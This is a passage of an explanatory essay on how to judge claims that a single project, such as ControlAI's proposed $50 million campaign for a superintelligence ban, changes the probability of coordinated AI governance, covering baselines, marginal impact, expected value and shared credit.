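# Can one project change the chance of coordinated AI governance, and how should such claims be judged?

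## What does it mean to say that one project shifts the probability of coordinated AI governance?

AI governance means the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that limit how people build and use artificial intelligence. It is coordinated when several companies or several governments accept the same limits, so that none falls behind the others by complying. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and identifies three reasons researchers give for seeking such limits across borders. AI hardware comes from a global supply chain, so checking compliance will probably require international cooperation. Harm from AI crosses national borders. And states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety to keep up.

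Many people try to bring this kind of coordination about, and some of them put numbers on their efforts. For example, a campaign group might tell a donor that with $2 million a year for lobbying, it can raise the chance of a treaty on advanced AI between the United States and China from 20% to 21%. Real claims are similar but often leave parts out. The published estimate for the campaign organisation ControlAI, for instance, is about a 10% chance of an international ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) for $50 million a year. To assess the first claim, the donor needs to know what counts as the treaty, what the two percentages mean, and how much better the world would be with the treaty than without it.

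Here a project is any bounded effort whose effect is in question, such as an organisation, a campaign, a report, an open letter or an essay. The effort has to be bounded so that we can imagine what would happen without it. For example, a donor deciding whether to fund one group's lobbying budget for 2027 can try to imagine the year without that lobbying. It is hard to say what the absence of "the AI safety movement" would consist of, because the movement has no clear boundaries.

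### The event and the date

A coordinated outcome is a specified event, with a date, in which several companies or governments accept common limits on AI. Such events can differ greatly in importance.

The lightest form of coordination is a joint commitment by companies. In September 2026, the same month that heads of leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace, several industry leaders met at President Trump's invitation and signed a text that relies mostly on companies policing themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A company can usually abandon such a commitment with only some embarrassment.

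National law is harder to leave, since it binds every developer within a country's reach, including those who never agreed to it. Such laws usually classify models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Scholefield and colleagues recount that the European Union's AI Act puts general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in a class with "systemic risk", and that an executive order from President Biden set reporting duties from 10²⁶. President Trump later revoked that order, so even a legally binding rule can be short-lived.

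The range is even wider between governments. In a framework convention, states accept general duties and leave the details to later protocols. A verified treaty contains the limits themselves and gives each party a way to check that the others keep to them. Scholefield and colleagues propose a verified treaty. Auditors would examine models trained with more than a set amount of computation, along with the developer's security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable.

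Even "a treaty with a computation threshold" can describe several different events. Among the proposals in the same review, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil put the threshold at 10²¹ operations, Tolga Bilge at 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵, ten thousand times the lowest figure. Bilge would also reserve all training above his threshold for a joint international laboratory and forbid anyone to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil want states to meet at least once a year to review the threshold, because better algorithms need less computation for the same result. Under such a treaty, the limit may change within three years of signing.

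A probability means nothing until someone specifies the event and the date. A specific claim would be "By 31 December 2030 the United States and China have both ratified an agreement that caps training computation and admits outside inspectors." Removing the inspectors can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged, because every world with an inspected cap is also a world with a cap. The same is true of moving the date to 2040. A forecaster could consistently give 2% to the strict version and 40% to a loose one, such as "some joint statement on AI by 2040". When the claim is vague, a campaigner can combine the probability of the loose version with the benefits of the strict one without either she or the donor noticing.

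### Marginal impact

Marginal impact is the chance of the coordinated outcome with the project minus its chance without the project, in percentage points:

marginal impact = P(outcome if the project is done) − P(outcome if it is not)

The first term is the success probability. Campaigners most naturally quote this number, but it doesn't measure their effect. In the donor's example it is 21%, and 20 of those points would be there without the project. The second term comes from the baseline, which is what would happen without the project, including what others would do instead.

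The "if" in the formula is causal. It refers to what would follow if someone decided for or against the project, with everything before that decision unchanged. Comparing how often treaties appear in years with and without campaigns can give a very different answer.

Suppose that favourable and hostile years are equally common, and that governments reach an agreement in 40% of favourable years and 5% of hostile ones. Suppose also that campaigns have no effect, but donors prefer to back likely winners, so they pay for a campaign in 80% of favourable years and only 20% of hostile ones. Agreements will then occur in 33% of the years with a campaign (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5%) and 12% of the years without one (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5%). The 21-point gap is due entirely to the donors' timing. To measure a campaign's causal effect, we have to compare the chance of agreement with and without the campaign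 in the same year. Here that chance is 40% in a favourable year and 5% in a hostile one whether or not donors pay for a campaign, so the marginal impact is zero. If donors instead preferred to fund campaigns in hostile years, the error would run the other way, and a useful campaign could look harmful.

It is also not enough that the treaty came after the campaign. The campaign could have had a large effect, had no effect, or delayed a treaty that was coming anyway.

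### What the percentages mean

The 20% in the example is a degree of belief, which is how strongly a person with certain evidence expects the event. It cannot be an observed frequency, because the years to 2030 will happen only once. A choice between bets shows what the number means. Someone who puts the treaty at 20% is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if the treaty exists by the date and a ticket that pays $100 if a ball drawn blindly from an urn is red, when 20 of the urn's 100 balls are red. Some philosophers hold that a single event also has an objective chance, which depends on the state of the world and not on anybody's evidence. Even if they are right, no one can measure that chance directly, so the donor still has only an estimate.

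A degree of belief can still be well or badly supported. It should be based on how often comparable negotiations have succeeded, what the governments concerned have said and signed, and whether the technical means of checking an agreement exist. The forecaster's record also matters. About one in five of the events she gave a 20% chance should have happened. A single result cannot settle the matter, since a 20% forecast of a treaty in 2029 would be neither refuted by a treaty that year nor confirmed by the lack of one.

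A project's marginal impact is harder to test than an ordinary forecast, because it is the difference between two beliefs, one about the world with the project and one about the world without it, and only one of those worlds will ever exist. A shift of one percentage point is also very small compared with the margin of error in anyone's political judgement. Even if history could be rerun, a statistician would need roughly 25,000 runs with the project and as many without it to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 21% from 20% at the conventional 5% significance level. A claim of a one-point shift therefore has to rest much more on an argument about which minister or executive would act differently, and why, than on a count of past cases.

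Claims about probability should also distinguish percentage points from relative change. Moving from 20% to 21% and moving from 1% to 2% are both increases of one percentage point, but the first is a relative increase of 5% and the second doubles the chance. If a group says that it "raises the chance by 10%", it may mean from 20% to 30% or from 20% to 22%. Relative figures can make a small change look large, especially when the starting probability is low. For example, a project that triples the chance of a treaty from 0.1% to 0.3% has raised it by 0.2 percentage points. A donor comparing projects should look at percentage points because, if the value of the outcomes is held fixed, each extra point adds the same expected benefit whatever the starting probability.

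### Added utility

How large that benefit is depends on the worth of the outcomes. Added utility is the expected value of the world with the project minus the expected value of the baseline. To compute it, list the scenarios that could come about, multiply the probability of each by its value and add up the products. Do this once for the world with the project and once for the world without it, and subtract:

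added utility = Σ (probability × value, with the project) − Σ (probability × value, without it)

In the simplest case, a coordinated outcome is worth 100 and an uncoordinated one is worth 0, in arbitrary units. Without the project, the chance of coordination is 20%, so the expected value is 0.20 × 100 + 0.80 × 0 = 20. If the project raises the chance to 21%, the expected value rises by 1, to 21.

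Now suppose the same project also improves the agreement, say because its researchers develop a better inspection method, so that the coordinated outcome is worth 110. The expected value with the project is 0.21 × 110 = 23.1, and the added utility is 3.1. Of this, 1 comes from the extra percentage point of probability, 2 from the better terms in the 20% of cases where an agreement would have come about anyway (0.20 × 10), and 0.1 from the better terms in the extra 1%. The probability shift accounts for less than a third of the total, so judging the project by marginal impact alone would miss most of its value.

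The group could also raise the probability of an agreement but lower its expected value. If it gains the extra percentage point by helping to weaken the agreement, the expected value falls once the agreement is worth less than about 95.2, since 0.21 × 95.2 is roughly 20. A 5% loss in quality is enough to cancel a 5% relative gain in probability.

Much of the disagreement about such projects is about the value of the uncoordinated world, which the example set at 0. When a project changes only the probability of coordination, the utility it adds is the change in probability multiplied by the difference in value between the two worlds. Someone who expects things to go tolerably without a treaty, and values that world at 60, would calculate that a one-percentage-point shift adds 0.4. A more worried person who values it at 0 would calculate 1. They can therefore rank the project differently even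 if they agree on every probability.

When there are more than two scenarios, a single probability can hide most of a project's effect. In the invented figures below, a project makes a voluntary declaration more likely and a verified treaty slightly less likely, perhaps because governments that have signed a declaration feel less pressure to negotiate a treaty.

| Scenario | Value | Chance without project | Chance with project |
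|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 70% | 60% |
| Voluntary declaration | 10 | 25% | 36% |
| Verified treaty | 100 | 5% | 4% |

The chance of "some coordination" rises from 30% to 40%, but the expected value rises only from 7.5 to 7.6.

### Where coordination stands in December 2026

The newest agreement among governments and AI companies is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and says the statement remains open. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. The developers that signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to disclose known risks, to support outside evaluation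 "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to have ways of shutting their models down, even during training. The call sets no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, and the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The Paris Call would therefore fulfil a forecast of a joint declaration that includes shutdown mechanisms, but not a forecast of common limits on risk.

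On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. He urged member states to develop it within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). According to the UN News Service report in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he asked states to begin discussions, which is far more likely to happen than a finished framework.

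In September, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the United States and China had agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. On 19 November their presidents agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump spoke against global AI rules the same day. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that the two leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side has explained how that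 would work. These announcements describe no binding limit on AI shared by the two countries.

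## What does a published claim of this kind say, and what does it leave out?

In April 2026, ControlAI published *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour. They put the chance of an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) at about 10% if ControlAI has $50 million a year to spend, and at about 30% if it has around $500 million. They call the 10% a long shot and say the budget needed for it could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million.

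Two different events would count as success. In the first, the United States, China and other major powers decide that a ban serves their own interests and try to enforce it worldwide. In the second, China or other countries stay out, but the countries behind the ban are strong enough to deter them from building superintelligence. The 10% covers both, so the chance of a ban that China has joined is presumably lower. The only time frame given is "the next few years".

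### How the authors arrived at 10%

In a footnote, Miotti and colleagues explain that they produced the probabilities "mostly by gut feeling", with six barriers in mind:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while it grows very fast.
2. The low end of its detailed estimates, such as the number of advert views per dollar, turns out to be right.
3. The approach works at $50 million a year, and donors keep paying if a ban takes longer than a year.
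4. Superintelligence becomes one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States and two or three other major countries.
5. The governments that champion a ban understand the danger well enough to take measures that work, and public debate does not become too confused for that.
6. These governments secure a ban that the major powers join, or one strong enough to deter those who refuse.

When readers asked for the reasoning, one author replied that two of the three had guessed independently and both had come close to 10% and 30%. This author had first given each barrier a probability, assuming ControlAI had passed the earlier ones, but then abandoned the calculation and went with a gut feeling, which the exercise had lowered a little.

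The agreement between the two guesses is weak evidence, because people who have worked on the same plan, with the same data and hopes, are likely to make the same mistakes.

### Why they think a ban is within reach

Miotti and colleagues believe the main obstacle is lack of awareness, which they blame on experts who worry about extinction from AI in private but talk about milder risks in public. ControlAI's staff have met lawmakers more than 300 times, and most of the lawmakers had never heard anyone explain the extinction risk.

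Their account of how awareness could lead to a treaty starts with the officials who negotiate on national security. These officials rarely take bold positions on their own. They respond to colleagues, the news, legislators and voters, so a ban can become a priority if pressure comes from all of these at once. The authors also think that people must understand the danger of extinction in particular, because a ban would require countries to give up economic and military advantages, and a government that was only vaguely uneasy about AI would settle for weaker measures.

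The authors think $50 million might be enough because they expect little organised resistance. They argue that almost nobody would knowingly risk human extinction. American campaigns over abortion spent roughly $400 million in 2024, but the authors think much of such spending goes towards countering the other side.

But people can want to survive and still oppose a ban. A minister who puts the risk of extinction at one in a thousand, and expects superintelligence to cure diseases and strengthen the army, has a reason to oppose one. The argument therefore depends on most people who hear the case coming to believe that the risk is large. Opponents of strict limits also have good access to government. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, counts at least 530 meetings on AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024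 to the end of 2025, against about one for ControlAI. Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI. One of the plan's authors has replied that the industry already spends hundreds of millions of dollars on lobbying and would not spend much more in response to ControlAI's growth. Even if that is right, the existing lobbying still makes a ban harder to get.

The last part of the case is that ControlAI can grow by repeating what it already does. Its staff brief lawmakers, ask them to sign a statement, and then encourage them to speak in public, counting the results at each stage. With $50 million a year, ControlAI would hire about 18 people to brief Congress, enough in principle to meet every member within three to six months. It would also match the current British effort in every other G7 country and in European Union institutions.

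Another $16 million would buy between 700 million and 5.3 billion advert views, at $3 to $23 per thousand. Near the low end, each American adult would see the adverts about three times, but the authors think people need seven to ten viewings to remember a message. They would therefore target perhaps a tenth of adults, who would each see the adverts about 30 times. They also expect to expand their mailing list from 180,000 people to 2 million within a year. About 2% of subscribers currently contact their lawmakers when asked, so an appeal to the larger list would produce about 40,000 messages if that rate held.

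These calculations are useful because a donor can check them, but they mostly concern the early barriers. The authors offer no comparable calculation of how 40,000 messages would lead to an American negotiating position, or how that position would lead to Chinese consent. They prioritize the G7 because it contains the most powerful countries that they are confident voters can influence. China is not one of them, so ControlAI would have to rely on the governments it had persuaded to win over or deter Beijing.

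### What the campaign has achieved

*ControlAI's 2025 impact report* (Miotti, 2026) states that ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. In Canada, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and parliamentary hearings followed. In Britain, where about three advisers do this work, 125 politicians had signed the campaign's statement by 5 May 2026, sixteen months after the first approach. After a meeting, about half of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed.

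To judge whether ControlAI had recruited supporters quickly, lgonza compared it with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, took about five and a half years to recruit 246 parliamentarians, or around 45 a year. ControlAI has recruited about 94 a year, for a cause that few politicians had heard of. But 32 of its 125 supporters sit in devolved legislatures, and about half of the rest are in the House of Lords, which leaves fewer than 50 members of the House of Commons. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, recruited 87 in about a year, although it had a sympathetic press and majority support in the polls.

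The British statement that the 125 politicians signed describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but it does not mention a ban. The Canadian version, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, calls for the government to negotiate an international regime that prohibits superintelligence. Luciana Berger, the peer leading the British campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that she would consider it a success if Britain invested in its own AI and formally recognized the threat, "with guardrails put in place". A count of signatures on the British statement therefore overstates how many politicians have endorsed ControlAI's goal.

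In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer urged the government to champion an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain and oblige the government to seek a global ban. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then signed a letter asking the prime minister to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

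The UK government declined to back the ban and was considering narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Out-Law notes that bills of this type very rarely become law. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed their own ban on 23 September, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

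ControlAI has shown that it can recruit politicians cheaply and get a bill before a parliament. It has not yet persuaded a major government to seek a ban, which is most of the difficulty. Its successes also complicate the case for giving it $50 million a year, because it achieved them without that money, and the more it can do on its present budget, the higher the chance of a ban without the extra funding.

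### The missing baseline

Miotti and colleagues estimate a 10% chance of a ban with the money, but they do not estimate the chance without it. The money would add 5 percentage points if the chance without it were 5%, but only 1 point if that chance were 9%.

The choice of baseline also matters. Someone deciding whether to fund ControlAI's expansion needs to know the chance of coordinated AI governance if ControlAI stays at its present size, rather than the chance if it closes.

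The baseline also affects how the two budgets compare. Going from $50 million to $500 million adds 20 points for $450 million, or about 0.044 points per million dollars. What the first $50 million buys depends on where the chance started:

| Chance of a ban without the money | Points added by the first $50 million | Points per million, first $50 million | Points per million, next $450 million |
|---|---|---|---|
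| 0% | 10 | 0.2 | 0.044 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.1 | 0.044 |
| 9% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.044 |

Without a baseline, a donor cannot tell whether ControlAI's returns rise or fall as it grows. They fall if the baseline is below about 7.8% and rise if it is above. With a baseline of 0%, the full $500 million returns an average of 0.06 percentage points per million (30 points divided by 500), but each additional million after the first $50 million returns less than that. A donor who used the average to judge a later gift would expect too much from it. With a baseline of 9%, the later money returns more than twice as much per million as the first $50 million.

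Even the 0.044 is an average over a very wide range of budgets, so the return on the fifty-first million could be far higher or lower.

The plan also leaves the number of years unclear, which could change a donor's decision. One reader asked whether the 10% was the chance after one year at $50 million or after several. If success takes five years of funding, the cost is $250 million, and even with a baseline of zero the return falls from 0.2 to 0.04 percentage points per million dollars. If there is instead a new 10% chance each year, the chance over five years is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

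### Multiplying the barriers

A more explicit method would be to estimate the chance of passing each barrier, given that ControlAI has passed the earlier ones, and multiply the results. With six barriers, the overall chance is 26% if each estimate is 80%, 12% if each is 70%, and 1.6% if each is 50%. If the chance is the same for all six, it must be about 68% per barrier for an overall chance of 10%, and about 82% for an overall chance of 30%.

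The result is very sensitive to overconfidence. If someone estimates each step at 80% when the true probability is 70%, their total will be more than double the correct one. No available evidence could distinguish 70% from 80% for something like the internal culture of an organisation that has not yet grown.

The barriers are also unlikely to be equally hard. Suppose ControlAI has an 80% chance of passing each of the first five. Its chance of passing all five is then 33%, so it needs about a 31% chance at the sixth to reach 10% overall. That 31% is the chance of an effective ban once superintelligence had become a leading political issue and several governments were championing a ban for the right reasons. President Trump's rejection of global AI rules in November 2026 makes 31% look high, but he spoke before the issue had the prominence that the fourth barrier requires, and some politicians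 would change their position if it became that prominent.

Multiplication can also make a project look hopeless when it isn't. An analyst can divide almost any step into smaller ones. If she splits each of the six barriers in two and gives each half an 80% chance, the total drops from 26% to 7%, although nothing in the world has changed. To keep the total at 26%, she would have to give each half about 89%. The author who abandoned the calculation had a similar worry, that adding more barriers can push an estimate down as far as one likes.

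Another error is to treat the steps as independent when they share a common cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious AI accident in the next few years, and ControlAI has a 90% chance of passing each barrier if it happens and a 10% chance if it does not. The overall chance of passing any one barrier is then 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But if the accident happens, ControlAI has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of passing all six, so the correct total is about 27%, roughly 17 times higher. An analyst can avoid this mistake by estimating the chance of passing each barrier assuming ControlAI has passed all the earlier ones, because in that case the accident has very probably happened.

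Some of the barriers may not be necessary either. Even if adverts cost more than expected, a crisis could still bring about a ban. The product of the six probabilities would leave out that possibility, so it would understate the chance of a ban with the project. But many such routes to a ban would also be open without ControlAI's expansion, so they raise the baseline too.

### The dispute over the title

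The plan's original title was "$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI". One reader called it clickbait because the only support for the figure was the footnote about gut feeling. The same reader complained that the text didn't explain why the larger budget should give 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%. Another thought the authors were enormously overestimating their chances, and asked for a forecasting record that would give people reason to trust them.

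Other readers thought this unfair. Some said that people in their community often state gut-level probabilities just to show how confident they are. One argued that skill on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might be little evidence of the ability to run a charity, and that a dishonest organisation could fake a record or hire someone who had one. The reader who had asked for the record answered that annual reports could serve instead of prediction markets if they showed that ControlAI had forecast its own costs and results and had usually been right.

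The authors replied that any model of something as chaotic as public opinion must rest on guesses, however elaborate the model is. A reader had also called the title clickbait. The author who answered still thought it was acceptable, but they changed it to *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, and the reader withdrew the complaint.

The change was an improvement. A guess can be an honest report of confidence, and donors can at least learn from this one that the authors expect to fail. But it gives donors little reason to adopt the same number, and readers who see it at the start of the title will expect the text to justify it. ControlAI could partly meet the demand for a forecasting record by publishing forecasts for its current budget and scoring them a year later, though accurate forecasts about mailing lists and meetings would be weaker evidence of its judgement about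 treaties.

### Claims without a number

Most projects make their case without giving a probability. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is named after the failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control. Its president, Rufo Guerreschi, wants the United States and China to lead a treaty on AI. He argues that everything depends on Trump and Xi, and that Xi has already called for global governance, so the task is to persuade Trump. His coalition is trying to reach about a dozen people who could influence Trump, including JD Vance, Sam Altman and Steve Bannon.

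This is nearly the opposite of ControlAI's approach, which depends on awareness throughout society. Guerreschi gives three reasons to fund the coalition: almost nobody else is building political coalitions for an AI treaty, 2025 to 2027 may offer better conditions than any later period, and the work is cheap. With $60,000 and more than 1,500 volunteer hours, the coalition has brought together 10 organisations and over 40 advisers and written a strategy memo of more than 350 pages. It was seeking another $150,000 to $400,000.

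The coalition produced the advisers and pages, and they don't show that anyone close to Trump has changed position. The argument from timing is also weaker than it looks, because if Xi wants an agreement and Trump's advisers are already worried, a treaty is more likely with or without the coalition's work. Trump and Xi did agree on "minimum guardrails" in November 2026, within the period Guerreschi had singled out, but a donor can't tell from that alone whether the coalition contributed.

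lgonza makes a different claim without a probability, that funding ControlAI's outreach is among the most cost-effective options for people who take extinction from superintelligence seriously. The main evidence is the speed at which ControlAI recruits politicians. That supports a claim about the cost of a signature, but a donor who wants to know the cost of a percentage point still needs an estimate of how much each signature raises the chance of a ban. The article itself leaves open whether parliamentary support will turn into policy.

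When a claim gives no number, a donor can still calculate how large an effect the project would need to match another one. Suppose the coalition receives the full $400,000 and its treaty would be worth as much as ControlAI's ban. To match the most favourable figure for ControlAI, 0.2 percentage points per million dollars, the coalition would have to raise the chance of a treaty by 0.08 percentage points, for example from 5% to 5.08%. Whether that is plausible depends on which of the dozen people the coalition can reach.

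## What would have happened without the project, and how is shared credit counted?

ControlAI's estimate lacks a baseline, and a donor who wants to supply one has several to choose from. A simpler case is the group that asks for $2 million for lobbying and expects the money to raise the chance of a treaty from 20% to 21%. Each row below uses invented figures to describe a different baseline to compare with that 21%.

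| World without the project | Chance of a treaty | Marginal impact | What the comparison is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group never existed | 17% | 4 points | Judging everything the group has done since it began |
| The group stays at its present size and nobody else reacts | 20% | 1 point | A first estimate of what the new money buys |
| The money and the new staff go to their next best use, research on inspections | 20.4% | 0.6 points | Choosing where to give or work |
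| Another group does the same lobbying | 20.7% | 0.3 points | Checking whether the work would get done anyway |

If the donor refused, the result would usually be a mixture of these. Suppose there is a 30% chance that another group would take over the lobbying, and that the money and staff would otherwise go to research. The expansion then adds about 0.5 points (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6).

The donor's next best use of the money may have nothing to do with treaties. If she would otherwise have bought malaria nets, the chance of a treaty without her gift is 20%. That figure doesn't include the lives the nets would have saved, so she has to count them under added utility.

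### How other people react

Replacement affects individuals as well as organisations. If a lobbyist turns down a job at the group, the runner-up takes it, so by accepting she adds only the difference between her work and the runner-up's. Sometimes the same result would have happened without the intervention, but later. In the comments on Joey's *Triple counting impact in EA* (2018), an essay about charities that claim the same success, someone from the careers adviser 80,000 Hours explains that it rarely claims more than 30% of the credit for a change in a person's career plans, and usually assumes that the person would have made the same change anyway, between six months and four years later.

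Another commenter had assessed policy groups for the donor adviser Founders Pledge. At first the assessors asked each group how much credit it deserved for a policy change and got answers such as 40%, but the commenter could not tell what that number meant. It worked better to ask when the policy would have changed if the group had done nothing, although that is very hard to answer.

A gift can also displace other donors. Sempere's *Shapley values* gives an example in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on nets. Britain's aid department would have spent $500,000 on the same nets, but instead spends it on something half as valuable. The foundation therefore adds the equivalent of $750,000, which is its own $1 million, minus the department's $500,000, plus the $250,000 worth of good that the department does elsewhere.

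The opposite happens when a project draws in other funders. If the foundation's million leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would have spent on something half as valuable, the project's total impact is worth $1.2 million. Advocacy groups can draw in much more than they spend. According to one commenter on Joey's essay, the Clean Air Task Force and others began campaigning for pollution rules on coal plants in the 1990s, and Bloomberg now funds that work with hundreds of millions of dollars. The commenter thinks that without those early campaigns, environmental groups might be working on something much worse.

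When a new donor funds a treaty group, a foundation that already supports the group might cut its grant, or it might give more because the group now looks established. The donor can ask the foundation what it intends to do, so this is one of the easier parts of the baseline to check.

### Parallel efforts

Suppose several groups work independently for the same agreement, each has a 10% chance of securing it, and one success is enough. One more group makes a difference only if it succeeds and all the others fail. With k other groups, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ. The extra group therefore raises the chance of an agreement by 10 percentage points if it is alone, 5.9 if there are five others, and 3.5 if there are ten.

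Even these figures are probably too generous for AI treaties, because most of the groups depend on the same presidents and legislators and so tend to fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments are receptive, and that each group has a 50% chance of success if they are and no chance if they aren't. Each group still has a 10% chance overall, but adding one group to five others raises the chance that at least one succeeds by only 0.3 percentage points, and adding one to ten others raises it by 0.01 points. That chance can't exceed 20%, however many groups there are.

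A group adds more to the overall chance of success if it would fail for different reasons from the others. ControlAI depends on public awareness, and Guerreschi's coalition depends on a few people close to Trump. A donor who already supports one of them, and thinks their chances are similar, should give next to the other rather than to a group that uses the same method as the first.

### Efforts that need one another

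Sometimes several efforts must all succeed for any of them to matter. Suppose a treaty needs a reliable inspection method, American backing and Chinese consent. A different group works on each, with an independent 50% chance of success, so the chance of a treaty is 12.5%. If any group closes and nobody replaces it, the chance falls to zero, so each group has a marginal impact of 12.5 percentage points.

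Each group would have the same marginal impact even if they were rivals. In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, Manheim imagines three teams that each have an independent 50% chance of producing a COVID-19 vaccine, when only one vaccine is needed. A team makes a difference only if it succeeds and the other two fail, which also has a 12.5% chance.

| | Chance with all three groups | Chance with two | Marginal impact of each | Sum of the three impacts |
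|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | 87.5% | 75% | 12.5 points | 37.5 points |
| All three must succeed | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5 points | 37.5 points |

The three impacts add up to far less than the chance that the groups produce together when one success is enough, and to three times that chance when all three must succeed.

When other groups become more likely to succeed, a donation to one group adds less if a single success is enough, but more if all the groups must succeed. Suppose three groups each have a 50% chance, and a donor can raise one group's chance to 60%. Her money adds 2.5 percentage points to the overall chance of success in either case. If the other two groups' chances rise to 90%, it adds only 0.1 points when one success is enough but 8.1 points when all three are necessary. So before a donor decides that a field is too crowded, she needs to know whether the groups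 in it are attempting the same task or different parts of one task.

Past results can be a poor guide to the effect of further effort when several efforts only succeed together. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe a farmer who has to move a lump of hardened magma that takes two people to lift. One worker alone achieves nothing. If the farmer concludes that a second would achieve nothing either, she won't hire one, and the lump will stay in her field. Côté and Steuwer think charity evaluators make this mistake when they predict the effect of the next dollar from the effect of the last one. This method works for bednets but fails for campaigns that have to overturn a social norm before they do much good.

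If an institute has worked on AI inspections for five years and no treaty has followed, it could be useless, or it could lack a partner. Any unsuccessful group can say it lacks a partner, so a donor should ask what is missing, who is likely to supply it, and what the institute will have ready when they do.

### The marginal risk of one more developer

Some AI developers use the same arithmetic to estimate a new system's marginal risk, meaning the extra risk it creates given that other companies are already building similar ones. In *Marginal Risk is BS*, Krueger says he thinks this makes something silly look reasonable. He argues that with three to ten leading developers, each must account for a tenth to a third of the total risk, which is still far too much if the risk is human extinction.

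A commenter replied with a model in which each developer has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone. The first one to appear decides the outcome, and there is a 10% chance that it is safe. The chance of catastrophe is then 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. The third developer adds 2.9 points, about a thirtieth of the total. Krueger added a footnote accepting that his simple division overestimates marginal risk.

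But the total risk can still be high when each company adds little to it. Each of the three companies can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would lower the risk by only 2.9 points, but the risk would fall by 89.3 points if all three withdrew. Krueger also points out that small increases add up. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

The philosopher Derek Parfit describes the extreme version of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. His death is overdetermined, meaning that it has more than one sufficient cause. Given what the other does, neither shooter makes any difference. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself.

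The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company's main reason was that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down.

Parfit's account partly supports this defence. He assigns responsibility to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If a company would stop once its rivals stopped, the rivals could prevent the harm alone, so the company is not in that group. But outsiders can rarely check whether a company would stop, and if every company offers the same defence, none will stop first.

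According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's new risk reports are supposed to discuss models that are dangerous in absolute terms, even if they add little marginal risk. Governments need to know the absolute risk because they can restrain all developers at once.

### Dividing the credit

Good outcomes can be overdetermined too. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at roughly the same time, so it would have existed even if one of them had never worked on it. If credit goes only to people who made a difference, neither man deserves any.

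When several contributions are each necessary, the same rule gives out too much credit. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a speaker who wins a debate by two judges' votes to one. The speaker and the two judges who voted for the speaker were each necessary for the win, so the rule gives all three full credit for it.

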